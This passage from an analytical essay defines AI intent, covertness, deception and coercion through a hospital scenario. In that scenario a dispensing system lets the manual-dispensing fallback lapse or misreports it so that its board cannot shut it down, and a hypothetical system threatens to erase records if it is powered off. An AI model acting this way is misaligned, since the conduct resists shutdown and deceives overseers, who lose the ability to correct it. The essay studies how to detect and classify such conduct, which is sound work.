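The conservative proposal covers far too much. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* uses "persuasion" for any influence directed at changing someone's beliefs or behaviour, and treats manipulation as one part of it. The proposal would largely remove that distinction. Almost any product whose training rewards continued use would count as manipulative. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that chooses the order of mathematics exercises. Its purpose is to change what students believe. A person can also consent to influence, for instance by asking a recommender system to encourage them to learn more mathematics.

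In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues turned a ban on influence into a training objective by requiring the system to leave people's mental states to develop as they would without its influence. In most of their examples, the only optimal policy was then to do nothing. They also proposed a milder rule, which allows influence if, under every set of preferences the person might come to have, the person would prefer the system's policy to inaction or be indifferent. A good tutor could satisfy this rule, but in some of the examples inaction was again the only policy that did.

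The conservative proposal can still make sense as a precaution, even if it is wrong as a definition. In the hospital, banning all incentivised influence leaves only keep, which is worth 2 to the board. Allowing it brings 2.5 if the system improves and −1 if it absorbs or misreports. If p is the chance of absorb or misreport, allowing influence is worth 2.5 − 3.5p on average, which is less than 2 when p is above one in seven. A board that couldn't tell the policies apart would then do better with the ban. This board, however, could have its pharmacists dispense by hand for a day to learn whether the fallback had lapsed and whether the system's report about it was true.

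## Testing for intent

A system can benefit from steering its overseer without intending to. Carroll and colleagues therefore treat intent as a separate axis. They describe a learning system that tries actions and happens upon one that is covert, harmful and rewarded. A definition that ignored intent would class this accident as manipulation. Excluding it requires a definition of intent for machines, and *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) reports that researchers still have no agreed formal one.

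### Whether the agent would still have acted

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted as it did had the action made no difference to that outcome. In the trolley problem, someone pulls a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a track where it kills one. They would have pulled the lever even if the one person had been sure to survive, so they intended to save the five but did not intend the death.

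The simple idea fails when an agent has two reasons to act and either would be enough. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a man who plants a bomb to kill two people who are having lunch together. He would have planted it for either death alone, so by a test that considers the deaths one at a time, he intended neither. Under their definition, he intended the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed anyway, would leave him no reason to act. That set contains both deaths. If he had wanted only one person dead, it would contain only that death.

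The full definition has two stages. An agent intends to affect a variable if the variable belongs to such a set. It intends to bring about a particular value of that variable if the value is possible under its action and no other possible value would be better for the agent.

Whether an agent has a reason to act depends on what else it could have done, so the analyst has to choose a reference set of alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative was not working, he intended both results. If the alternative was an equally paid job that would have pleased his parents instead, he intended only to impress her.

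In the hospital example, the verdict on intent can depend on the reference set. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare an action with the best alternative in the set, and suggest that the set may include what society regards as the moral choice. Here that would be *improve*, which earns the system 1, the same as *absorb*, so nothing has to be settled to make it just as good. A system that let the fallback lapse when it could have improved its service would then have intended nothing. If the effort of improving reduced its payoff by 0.1, and the set also contained *keep*, the system would have intended both to stay on and to avoid the effort. The calculations below compare each policy only with *keep*.

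### Criteria from criminal law

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, works instead from what courts require, mainly in England and the United States. A system directly intends a result if it meets four conditions:

- free agency: it could have acted differently
- knowledge: it can observe or infer the result
- foreseeable causality: by its own estimate, the action can cause the result
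- aim: it wants the result, or it had other actions that it estimated were less likely to cause the result

An intended result does not have to be likely. An assassin who fires from so far away that a hit is improbable still intends to kill. The steps necessary to reach an intended result are also intended. Ashton cites a 1960 case in which a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption, and the court found that he had intended to corrupt a public official.

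Under absorb, a dispensing system that can predict the board's response meets all four conditions. The board is certain to continue under absorb but has only an even chance of continuing under keep, so the second half of the aim condition holds whatever the system's reward is. Because the reward doesn't matter here, a court could apply the definition without knowing it, but the definition also becomes very broad. Ashton's main example of a side effect is the death of the passengers when a plane's owner bombs it for the insurance money. Leaving the bomb at home would have made the deaths less likely, so on a literal reading the owner aimed at them, although Ashton classes them as a side effect. Ashton defends the condition as a description of what courts already do when they cannot observe what the accused was thinking.

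### Ward's three conditions

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) returns to the counterfactual approach. Informally, an agent intends an outcome if another choice would become just as good for the agent once that outcome was guaranteed anyway. The paper's main change from the 2018 definition is to distinguish outcomes by the setting in which they occur, where a setting is one complete assignment of values to the background variables. The hospital has two settings: a good one, in which V is +4, and a bad one, in which V is −6 unless the system improves its service.

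A system that follows policy π intends an outcome in a given setting if it meets three conditions:

1. The outcome belongs to some set of outcomes, Y, and the setting belongs to the settings, W, in which the analyst guarantees that outcome.
2. With those guarantees in place, an alternative policy π̂ would earn at least as much as π does without them.
3. No smaller set of outcomes or settings would achieve this.

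The second condition is an inequality:

𝔼[R under π]  ≤  𝔼[R under π̂, with Y as it would be under π in the settings W]

The third condition removes side effects, because a guarantee that does nothing for the alternative policy cannot belong to the smallest set.

Ward and colleagues find two faults in the 2018 definition. It can count an outcome as intended when the agent cannot influence it, and it can fail to count the outcome for which the agent acted. Both faults arise because it counts only the best possible outcome as intended. For example, a recommender might show addictive content to keep people watching. Its best outcome is a user who falls asleep with the app running, which it cannot bring about. Under the 2018 definition, the recommender intends the viewing it gets from sleeping users but not the viewing it gets from the addictive content.

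The same thing can happen in the hospital example. Suppose the board always signs a long contract, worth 2 to the system, in the good setting, and an ordinary renewal is worth 1. In the bad setting, absorb secures a renewal and keep leads to a shutdown. The expected payoff is then 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 for absorb and 1 for keep. Under the 2018 definition, the system intends the long contract, which the board would have signed anyway, but not the renewal. Under Ward's definition, it intends the renewal, because guaranteeing a renewal in the bad setting would raise the expected payoff of keep to 1.5.

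Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner anticipated part of this problem. They observe that "hopes" is often a better word than "intends" when the outcome depends on chance, and that it may then make sense to count all reasonably good outcomes. Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in its own model of the world. An agent therefore cannot intend an outcome it doesn't believe it can influence.

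### The same paths as the control incentive

Ward and colleagues also prove that intent has the same graphical criterion as an instrumental control incentive, and that the criterion is again sound and complete. If no path runs from the decision through the outcome to the reward, guaranteeing the outcome cannot help the alternative policy, so the third condition excludes the outcome.

In the hospital diagram, the system could therefore intend values of V, K, E and the board's request, but not of the board's payoff, U. This means it never intends the board's loss itself, whatever the equations are.

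The two tests can still disagree, because the test for a control incentive removes an effect from the chosen policy, while Ward's test adds that effect to the alternative policy. In the earlier example, the upgrade obliged the system to disclose an old fault to the board. The system had a control incentive on the board's knowledge of the fault, even though disclosure lowered its reward. Under Ward's test, it did not intend the disclosure, because telling the board about the fault would not make the alternative policy, "keep", more attractive.

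The difference matters more for the policy that raised the bad value of V to +1 and also let K fall to −8. Neither variable had a control incentive on its own, because either change was enough to keep the system on. Ward's test finds intent for both. In the bad setting, if *keep* came with either K at −8 or V at +1, the board would continue and *keep* would earn 1. The intent test detects a lapse that the incentive test missed because service had also improved. But it would give the same result if the lapse were an accidental side effect of good service that left the pharmacists with nothing to dispense.

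### Absorb under three rewards

So far the hospital system has received a reward of 1 for staying on and 0 otherwise. A designer might instead reward it for cutting costs, and the same lapse could then have a different explanation. Suppose the hospital pays its pharmacists to practise dispensing by hand. Under absorb, the system stops scheduling the practice, which saves money and lets the fallback lapse. The saving needs a variable separate from K.

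The table compares three rewards. "Continuation" means that the analyst guarantees the board's decision to continue when V is −6.

| What the system earns | Absorb | Keep | Keep with continuation | Keep with the saving | Keep with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying on: 1 if it stays on | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Saving: 1 at once, whether or not it stays on | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed: 1, plus 0.2 for the saving, only if it stays on | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

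With the staying-on reward, if the board were guaranteed to continue, keep would earn 1, the same as absorb. The system therefore intended the board to continue when V is −6. It did not intend this when V is +4, because the board would have continued anyway and a guarantee there adds nothing. The system also intended the lapse, as a means to continuation. If K were −8 under keep in the bad setting, the board would choose to continue and keep would again earn 1.

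With the saving reward, "keep" still scores 0 and "absorb" scores 1 when continuation is guaranteed. Letting the fallback lapse would not raise the score of "keep" either, unless doing so also saved the money. The system therefore intended only the saving. The board's shutdown payoff is still −8, but this time its lock-in is a side effect.

With the mixed reward, guaranteeing continuation raises keep's expected reward to 1.0, still below absorb's 1.2. Guaranteeing the saving raises it to 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6, because the board still shuts the system down in the bad setting. Keep matches absorb only when both are guaranteed, so the system intended continuation jointly with the saving. An analyst who tested continuation alone would have wrongly concluded that it was a side effect.

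This result depends on the separate variable for the saving. Suppose the modeller left it out and wrote the 0.2 as a bonus for K being −8. Guaranteeing that value of K would then give *keep* the bonus and also persuade the board to continue, for a total of 1.2. The smallest set would contain only K, and continuation would no longer count as intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe the same problem with a student who studies for good grades, which in turn bring a job. The student values both, but under the definition does not intend to get the job, because fixing the grades also secures it. They solve the problem by adding a variable for the student's sense of accomplishment, which separates the value of good grades in themselves from the value of what they lead to.

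Ward's definition also takes no account of how much each reason matters. Suppose the saving is worth 1 at once and staying on is worth 0.01. Absorb earns 1.01, and keep with the saving earns 1.005. The system therefore counts as intending continuation, although it would have let the fallback lapse for the money alone. If the effort of absorb reduced its payoff by 0.01, to 1.00, the saving would be reason enough and continuation would become a side effect. An overseer should give little weight to a verdict that such a small change in payoff can reverse.

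### Foreseen side effects

Lawyers distinguish direct intent, which covers what a person aims at, from indirect or oblique intent, which covers side effects that the person knows are practically certain. In English law, a jury may find that a defendant intended a death if it was virtually certain and the defendant knew this. Ward and colleagues define only direct intent. In their example, a man burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy a neighbour's car. Under their definition, he does not intend to destroy the car.

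In a companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), Ashton shows that under the 2018 definition, the plane owner does not intend the deaths. Ashton adds a test for oblique intent that needs no information about the agent's reward. A side effect counts as obliquely intended if its probability exceeds a chosen threshold, either given the action or given that the agent achieves what it intended. The second condition covers a bomb with only a 1.5% chance of going off, because the deaths are unlikely overall but certain if the plan works.

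Suppose the threshold is 95% and the system can predict the effects of absorb. With the saving reward, the lapse is certain, so the system obliquely intends it. The board is worse off than under keep only when V is −6, which has a probability of 50%. That is below the threshold, so the system does not obliquely intend the board's loss. A closer legal category for that loss is recklessness, which the American Model Penal Code defines as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

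With the staying-on reward, combining the two tests can make the board's loss count as obliquely intended. By Ward's test, the system intended the board to continue when V is −6. If the board continues in that case, it is certain to get −6, whereas shutting down under keep would have brought 0. The loss could never be classified as intended by Ward's test alone.

Philosophers disagree about how much the distinction should matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* explains that the doctrine sometimes permits a harm as a foreseen side effect but forbids the same harm as a means to the same good end. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add that the good effects must outweigh the bad ones. The lapse lowers the board's average payoff from 2 to −1, so even a system that intended only the saving would have this excuse only if it saved the board more than 3.

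The doctrine also needs a reliable way to tell a means from a side effect. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) informally proposes removing whatever is involved in an effect and classing the effect as a side effect if the agent can still reach its goal. This test works badly when the overseer is an obstacle to the system's goal. Without the board, the system would stay on because nobody would shut it down. The removal test would therefore class the board's decision to continue as a side effect, even if the system let the fallback lapse to get that decision. Ward's test avoids this error because it leaves the board in the model and fixes what the board decides.

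An overseer might object that they have lost the same thing under the staying-on reward as under the saving reward. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) similarly objects that accounts of manipulation based on an intention to trick someone miss manipulation that emerges from a system's automated behaviour without any intention. The paper suggests that this threat may be even greater than that from people who deliberately use AI to manipulate.

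The objection is convincing on whether the board deserves protection or compensation, but intent still matters for choosing a remedy. Suppose the hospital moves the cost of the practice sessions to another budget, so that keep receives credit for the saving too. With the saving reward, keep then earns 1, and the system no longer has a reason to prefer absorb. With the staying-on reward, keep still earns only 0.5, and with the mixed reward it earns 0.6, compared with 1.2 for absorb. A system that intends to stay on will go on letting the fallback lapse or, if the hospital protects the fallback, will look for another way to secure the board's decision.

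### The same intent behind better service

*Improve* also passes the intent test. With the staying-on reward, *improve* earns 1, and *keep* also earns 1 once the analyst guarantees continuation in the bad setting. The system therefore improved its service intending the board to keep it on. The same calculation shows the same intent behind *misreport*. So an intention to be kept on, like the control incentive, is not by itself a fault.

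The difference lies in the means that each policy uses in the bad setting:

| Policy | Outcome the system intends | Means it intends | Change in the board's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorb | The board continues | K falls to −8 | −3 |
| Misreport | The board continues | E falls to −8 | −3 |
| Improve | The board continues | V rises to +1 | +0.5 |

Misreport is deceptive partly because the system intends the means. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses Ward's definition of intent in its account of deception, so misleading someone by accident does not count. Absorb leaves E at 0, so a definition that required an intention to deceive would not count it as manipulation.

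A regulator cannot separate absorb from improve by asking whether the system intended to harm the board. U has no arrow to the reward, so the system intends neither the loss of 3 under absorb nor the gain of 0.5 under improve. To separate them, the regulator has to judge the means themselves or measure what happens to the board.

### Inferring intent from behaviour

Ward's conditions refer to the system's model of the world and its reward, which an overseer may be unable to inspect. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second definition, based on behaviour. An analyst, who doesn't need to know the reward, guarantees an outcome in the real environment and watches whether the system changes its policy. If it does, and no smaller guarantee would have produced a change, the system behaviourally intended the outcome. Ward and colleagues try the method on game-playing agents and on the language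 model GPT-4.

The behavioural and subjective definitions of intent provably agree under two assumptions. The system must be robustly optimal, meaning it finds a best policy after every possible intervention. It must also depart from the alternative policy only when it does strictly better by departing. The proof uses one causal model for both definitions, so the analyst's model of the environment must also match the system's.

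The assumption about ties matters in the hospital example. With the staying-on reward, guaranteeing continuation makes keep and absorb equally good. If the system breaks ties in favour of keep, it will stop letting the fallback lapse and the analyst will correctly infer its intent, but if it has no preference, it may carry on with absorb and the analyst will miss the intent. With the mixed reward, even a system that favours keep will carry on with absorb when the analyst guarantees only continuation, because absorb still earns 1.2 and keep earns 1.0. The analyst has to think of guaranteeing the saving as well, without knowing that the system values it. Ward and colleagues accept that checking every relevant set of outcomes is infeasible in practice.

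A mismatch between the two causal models can also mislead the analyst. Ward and colleagues give a philosophers' example in which a man driving to his uncle's house to kill him accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The man wanted his uncle dead, but he did not intend this death, because he did not know who the pedestrian was. Similarly, a dispensing system that tracked only how likely a shutdown request was, and had no concept of the fallback, could intend the board to continue without intending the fallback to lapse.

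For language models, even the intervention is hard to do cleanly. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a model's beliefs depend heavily on context. A model also readily treats a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. If an overseer tells a model that it will stay on whatever happens, and the model then preserves the fallback, its beliefs may have changed, or it may be playing the role of a system that won't be shut down.

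Simpler systems raise the question of whether intent requires planning. Carroll and colleagues require something that an observer can understand as reasoning or planning. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers algorithms that learn which actions earn reward without building a model of their consequences. It cites a legal definition by which a person intends a result if they want it, believe that their action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. This definition does not require explicit planning, although the paper concedes that applying the word "belief" to such an algorithm may stretch its meaning.

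The behavioural definition also avoids the question of planning but, like the test for agency, it may apply only to the system together with its training process. If the hospital's system no longer learns, guaranteeing continuation now will not change its behaviour, and the test will show no intent. If the developer retrains it with the guarantee in place, it may learn to keep the fallback going, and the test will show intent in the system and its training process together.

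Lawyers may find this easier to accept than philosophers do. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that courts routinely infer or impute intent to allocate blame and manage risk, and that legal intent has never simply described someone's inner states. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests several sources for imputing an AI system's intention, including its designers' intention and its foreseeable effects. In the hospital, these two sources can lead to different conclusions. A developer who rewarded the system only for saving money may never have meant to lock the board in, but could have foreseen that pharmacists who stopped practising would lose the skill.

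## Testing for covertness, and whether open pressure is coercion instead

A system that improves its service and one that lets the fallback lapse may both intend the board to keep them on. They might differ in what Carroll and colleagues call covertness, the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to influence them. Someone who doesn't know about an influence can't consent to it and may fail to resist it.

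Knowing about an influence is different from knowing the facts. Under absorb, the board's belief error is 0 because the board knows that shutting the system down would bring −8, but it may still have no idea why.

### What the board may not know

The board could know up to three things about the lapse: that the fallback is gone, that the system's conduct caused this, and that the system acted this way to stay on.

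Carroll and colleagues also give a rule for sorting influences. An influence is persuasion if the person is aware of it and meaningfully assents to it, coercion if the person is aware of it but doesn't assent, and manipulation if the person is unaware of it. The table applies this rule to absorb.

| What the board knows | Covertness | Verdict under the rule | Board's request when V is −6 |
|---|---|---|---|
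| The loss | High | Possibly manipulation | Continue |
| The loss and the cause | Partial | Unclear | Continue |
| The loss, the cause and the purpose | None | Coercion, unless the board assents | Continue |

The board makes the same request in every row because −6 is better than −8, no matter who caused the loss or why. If the system confessed everything on the day of the decision, its conduct would count as coercion instead of manipulation under the rule, but its reward and the board's payoff would stay the same.

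The middle row is unclear because Carroll and colleagues leave open which kinds of ignorance matter. People may not know how a system makes decisions, how its developers trained it or even that it is operating. A board might know the system cancelled the pharmacists' practice sessions but assume it was only saving money.

If people's ignorance of an influence's purpose is enough to make it covert, improve can be covert too. Suppose the board thinks a routine update made the system better at unusual prescriptions, but the system actually learned to handle them because this kept it running. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, recommend identifying manipulative techniques by a reward for the influence, an intent to exert it and a low level of human awareness. Improve would meet all three criteria here. The hospital could make improve open by telling the board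 that the system's reward depends on staying on. But that general warning wouldn't make absorb open, because the board still wouldn't know which method the system was using.

The rule also depends on what the board has to assent to. A board that votes to continue assents to continuing, but not necessarily to the lapse that left it with no better choice. Suppose instead that, at the start, the system had proposed ending the practice sessions, explained the consequences and offered savings worth more than 3 to the hospital. The board could sensibly agree, since it loses 3 on average from absorb. The fallback would lapse just as completely, but with the board's assent.

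Lack of assent can't be enough for coercion. A board member who wants the pharmacists to dispense by hand again may know exactly why the system keeps improving and resent the improvement, but the system hasn't coerced that person by doing its job well.

### When telling the board makes a difference

Full disclosure on the day of the decision has no effect in the hospital model, but it could matter in practice. A system that removed one alternative so that it would be kept on may remove others, so learning its purpose could change the board's estimate of what continuing will bring. If the board expected a further loss of 3, continuing would be worth −9 in the bad case, and the board would shut the system down for −8. Disclosure changes the decision only if the expected further loss is more than 2.

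Disclosure before the lapse is much more useful, because the board can still do better than the −1 it gets if it learns too late. It could pay for the pharmacists to keep practising, which would be worth 2 minus the cost of the sessions. If the sessions cost more than 2, it could remove the system while the fallback still worked and get 0.

The value of a warning falls as the pharmacists lose their skills. Suppose K falls by 1 a month for eight months, and the board can stop the decline as soon as it learns of it but can't reverse it. Leaving aside the cost of the sessions, the results are:

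| Month in which the board learns | K stays at | Board's request when V is −6 | Board's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Shut down | 2 |
| 2 | −2 | Shut down | 1 |
| 4 | −4 | Shut down | 0 |
| 6 | −6 | Continue | −1 |
| 8 | −8 | Continue | −1 |

The board loses half a point on average for each month of delay until the sixth month. After that, shutting down is never better than continuing, and a warning has no value unless the hospital can rebuild the fallback.

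The system therefore benefits if the board doesn't know the fallback is fading, but once the fallback is gone, it benefits if the board knows, because the lapse can deter a shutdown only if the board is aware of it. So a rule that required the system to answer honestly only when the board was considering a shutdown would work in the system's favor.

For an early warning, the loss is the most important of the three facts. A board that knows it is losing its fallback can act without knowing why. If it also knows the cause, it may have an easier remedy, such as ordering the system to put the sessions back on the schedule. If it knows the purpose, it has reason to watch for other methods.

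Whether absorb counts as manipulation also depends on when the model begins. The philosopher Alan Strudler, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), considers it sufficient for manipulation that a chain of events changes a person's behaviour "only because the person is unaware of that chain". Absorb meets this condition if the model covers the full eight months, because a board that had known the chain at the start would have kept the fallback going. It does not if the model begins on the day of the decision, because by then the board would continue even if it knew the whole chain.

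*Knowledge, manipulation, and free will*, an online essay on what people should want from an AI system, similarly treats the narrowing of someone's options as coercion if they notice it and as manipulation if they don't. In one example, an AI butler knows how a man's breakfast will affect a momentous decision he has to make later. A reader suggests that the butler could explain the effect so that the man could choose to resist it. This works for breakfast because the man can still decide differently after eating. The board can't resist the lapse in that way, because knowing about it doesn't bring the pharmacists back.

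### Measuring covertness

The simplest way to measure covertness is to ask people whether they know what a system is doing. Carroll and colleagues point out two problems. People may be wrong about how the system works, and even its designers may not fully understand it. The question can also be leading, because people tend to agree with what an interviewer suggests. A board member who hears "Did you know that the system let the fallback lapse?" may say yes out of politeness or embarrassment.

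An open question would be safer, such as "What would happen if the system stopped tomorrow, and why?" The answer would show whether the board knew about the loss and what it believed had caused it.

Carroll and colleagues also suggest using people's understanding of a system as a proxy. Researchers already study whether tools that explain a model help people predict its behaviour, work with it or trust it to the right degree. An auditor could ask the board to predict whether the system will schedule next month's practice session, and whether it would do so if it were certain to stay on. A board that gets only the first prediction right knows what the system does but not why. But to mark the second prediction, the auditor needs the tests for intent to establish the system's purpose.

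It also matters whether the board could have found out. Susser and colleagues, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes them, call an influence hidden if people aren't conscious of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. If the staffing figures are in the board's monthly papers, the loss isn't hidden, even from a board that never reads them. The cause is harder to establish, because pharmacists might have left anyway. The purpose could stay hidden even from a diligent board if it had no access to the system's reward or training.

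Franklin and colleagues favour a broad definition of "subliminal techniques" that covers attempts to influence people who are likely to be unaware of the attempt, how it works or its effects on their thinking. A board that knows only about the loss is unaware of the attempt and how it works, so absorb would qualify. The next test is whether the technique significantly reduces the person's capacity to act according to their own values. Absorb probably doesn't, because the board still weighs its options correctly and picks the better one.

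A legal test could give a different result. The version of the EU's AI Act that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 refers to techniques that appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision. Franklin and colleagues propose that an informed decision requires comprehension, accurate information, freedom from manipulation and an understanding of the AI system's influence. A board that knows K exactly, but not how the system changed it, would lack that understanding, so its decision could count as uninformed under their proposal.

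### Deception and faulty mental states

Several definitions look for a fault in what the person believes or how they reason. The most precise is the definition of deception that Sahbane and colleagues use for structural causal games, which are causal models with more than one decision-maker. One agent deceives another about a proposition if:

- it intentionally causes the other agent's decision
- the other agent falsely believes the proposition
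- it does not believe the proposition itself

The weak signaller in the war game meets all three conditions. It intends to keep the target from attacking, because it would be content to retreat if the target were certain not to attack. Only the target believes that the signaller is strong.

Misreport also meets the conditions for deception in the bad case. The system intends the board to continue, the board falsely believes that K is −8, and the system acts on the fact that K is 0, which is why it lies. Under absorb, the board's belief is true, so the system does not deceive it about K.

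Sahbane and colleagues turn the definition into an algorithm that checks every setting of the model and reports deception if all the conditions hold in at least one setting. The check is easy in the hospital example, which has only two settings. But someone has to supply the proposition to check, and K may not be the only one worth checking.

Suppose the board wrongly thinks that the pharmacists' retirement caused the lapse. On the day of the decision, the algorithm would find no deception about this either, because under its definition an agent believes something only if the agent would act differently on seeing that it was false. The board would continue whatever the cause, so its mistake doesn't count as a belief.

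The result changes if the modeller adds an earlier decision, in which the board chooses whether to pay for practice sessions. Suppose the system says nothing as the pharmacists fall out of practice. The board acts as though they were still in practice and would pay for sessions if it saw that they weren't, so it has a false belief. If the system had announced the lapse, the board would have paid for sessions to preserve the fallback, and the system's reward would have been 0.5. If the board were certain not to intervene, announcing the lapse would earn 1, the same as silence. The system therefore intends the board's inaction. If the system also knows that the pharmacists are out of practice, a silent absorb is deceptive at this earlier stage, although the board knows the truth by the time it considers a shutdown.

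Kenton and colleagues reach the same result without requiring intent. They adapt a definition from research on animal communication. Under this definition, a signal is deceptive if the receiver's response benefits the sender and would be appropriate if the signal meant something that is in fact false. They add that withholding a signal can itself be a signal, because people expect an aligned AI system to cooperate with them. The board hears no warning and leaves the pharmacy's arrangements alone, which would be the right response if silence meant that the fallback was sound.

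Their separate definition of manipulation, which requires bypassed deliberation, a faulty mental state or pressure, applies more easily to misreport than to absorb. Under misreport, the board sees a false report, believes it and keeps the system on. Under an open absorb, the board deliberates soundly from true beliefs, so only pressure could make it manipulation.

The pressure clause applies only when someone would be worse off for not doing what the system says, and the board can't disobey a system that has said nothing. Suppose the system adds one true sentence: "I recommend keeping me on, because the pharmacy can no longer manage without me." The board would now be worse off for rejecting a recommendation, and the system brought that about, so the clause seems to apply. It is strange for the verdict to depend on that sentence, since the board already knew the pharmacy needed the system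 and would have kept it anyway.

Kenton and colleagues accept that their definition is broad enough to include jokes that briefly create a false belief, because they would rather know about harmless cases than miss harmful ones. The definition has a gap for "absorb" because they wrote it for a language agent's communication, and a system that schedules staff can change a board's position without communicating anything.

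Current evaluations of language models leave a similar gap. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which relies on transparent goals and on evidence that holds up under the target's scrutiny. The evidence for continuing holds up under any scrutiny from the board, because K really is −8. But if the system's purpose is hidden, its goals aren't transparent, and Absorb is neither rational persuasion nor manipulation.

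### Whether manipulation can work through a person's options

Some philosophers would say these definitions are right to exclude absorb. Joseph Raz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that "manipulation, unlike coercion, does not interfere with a person's options", but perverts the way the person reaches decisions or forms preferences. Absorb instead damages the board's options and leaves its reasoning intact.

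Faden and Beauchamp count the manipulation of options as one form of manipulation, and they start from how strongly an influence controls someone. In an example they wrote with Nancy King, a doctor makes clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best course but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. Refusing would be awkward, though not overwhelmingly difficult. The doctor has neither persuaded nor coerced the patient, and Faden, Beauchamp and King call such cases manipulation, though the patient may have understood the situation perfectly.

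Raz's distinction usefully separates two kinds of harm that need different remedies. Better information helps a person whose reasoning has gone wrong, but not a board that has lost its fallback. However, the distinction fits ordinary speech badly. People readily call the doctor's behaviour manipulative, and they say the same of a friend's threat to sulk, although both work by making one of the person's options worse.

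The friend's case is an example of a broader objection to covertness. Guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure are standard examples of manipulation, yet their targets almost always notice them. Carroll and colleagues' sorting rule would classify a guilt trip that the target recognises and resents as coercion, which seems too strong a word.

Defenders of covertness reply that manipulators hide their intentions. Radim Belohrad argues that manipulators always project intentions different from their real ones. Gregory Whitfield requires only that their methods obscure their intentions and make those intentions deniable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone, whose intention is obvious. Franklin and colleagues conclude more modestly that covertness is a good proxy for manipulation, but that one has to consider the cases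 where relying on it backfires.

The objection shows that manipulation does not have to be covert. An open absorb could therefore still be manipulation, but the objection does not establish that it is. Guilt trips seem to work through some weakness in the target, such as excessive guilt. Robert Noggle's recent account, which the encyclopedia describes, generalizes this by defining manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. The mistake can be a faulty mental state or giving in to pressure against one's own better judgement. The board makes neither kind of mistake when it accepts −6 to avoid −8.

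Other accounts that focus on reasoning lead to the same conclusion. Massimo Renzo, for instance, thinks manipulators interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons for action. Absorb gives the board a new, good reason to continue by making the alternative worse, but it doesn't stop the board from responding to its reasons.

Whitfield's definition makes the charge of manipulation easier to support. Cancelling practice sessions saves money, which gives the system a deniable explanation. If the board can't tell whether the system cancelled them to save money or to make the board dependent on it, absorb fits the definition even though K is common knowledge.

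The legal scholar Cass Sunstein discusses a closer everyday parallel, "sludge", which means deliberately making an action more difficult than necessary so that people won't choose it. For example, a subscription might take one click to start but a long phone call to cancel. The customer knows about the call and can still make it. Absorb makes the off switch difficult to use in a similar way, except that the difficulty comes after the board has pressed it.

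The meaning of the word "manipulation" may not settle the matter. Anne Barnhill suggests that, for many practical purposes, it is more useful to identify which feature of an influence prompted the complaint and ask whether that feature is a problem. For absorb, the feature is that the system made one of the board's options worse and gained from the result. Accusations of coercion usually start from the same feature.

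### Coercion without a threat

Carroll and colleagues cite Allen Wood's definition of coercion as limiting a person's acceptable choices to one. Coercion in this sense relies on the person's reasoning rather than damaging it, because a rational person will take the only acceptable choice. This describes the board well, but whether the definition applies depends on what counts as acceptable. When V is −6, the board can choose between −6 and −8. If anything below 0 is unacceptable, the board has no acceptable choice. It has exactly one only if the cut-off for acceptability lies above −8 and no higher than −6.

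Most people think coercion involves a threat. Robert Nozick's 1969 analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* summarises, makes this explicit. The table applies a simplified version of that analysis to a system that has let the fallback lapse in order to stay on, when V is −6.

| Nozick's condition | Does absorb meet it? |
|---|---|
| The coercer aims to stop the person from doing something | Yes, the system aims to prevent a shutdown |
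| The coercer communicates a claim | No |
| The claim is that the coercer will make the action less desirable if the person does it | No |
| The person finds the claim credible | No claim to believe |
| The person doesn't do it | Yes, the board continues |
| The person refrains partly to avoid the consequence | Only loosely: the board avoids −8, but nobody has announced it as a penalty |

Absorb isn't coercion on this analysis. Saying "the pharmacy can't cope without me" wouldn't be enough to make it coercion, because that is a warning about what will happen, not a threat to do something.

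A system trying to prevent its own shutdown can't carry out a threat once it is off, so it has to arrange the consequences beforehand. Suppose it set up a program to erase the hospital's prescription records whenever someone cut its power, and told the board. Almost everyone would call that a threat, although the system would be doing nothing when the records disappeared. So doing its damage in advance can't be what excuses absorb. The remaining differences are that, with absorb, the system has announced nothing and the loss happens whether or not the board presses the switch.

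Older writers disagreed about whether coercion needs a threat. For Thomas Aquinas, people are coerced when someone forces them so that they can't do the contrary. The board can still press the switch, so it isn't coerced in this sense. John Stuart Mill had a wider view. The marriage law of his day gave a husband everything his wife acquired and compelled her to live with him, and Mill saw "some ground for regarding every act done by her as done under coercion". His point was about her dependence, and he didn't require a separate threat for each act. The board's dependence is far milder, but it too affects every later decision about the system.

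Recent accounts focus less on the coercer's powers than on what happens to the victim. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* observes that most philosophical work since Nozick compares the victim's situation with a baseline, meaning how things stood beforehand. Such an account is easier to apply to absorb because it can use the same payoffs as the other tests.

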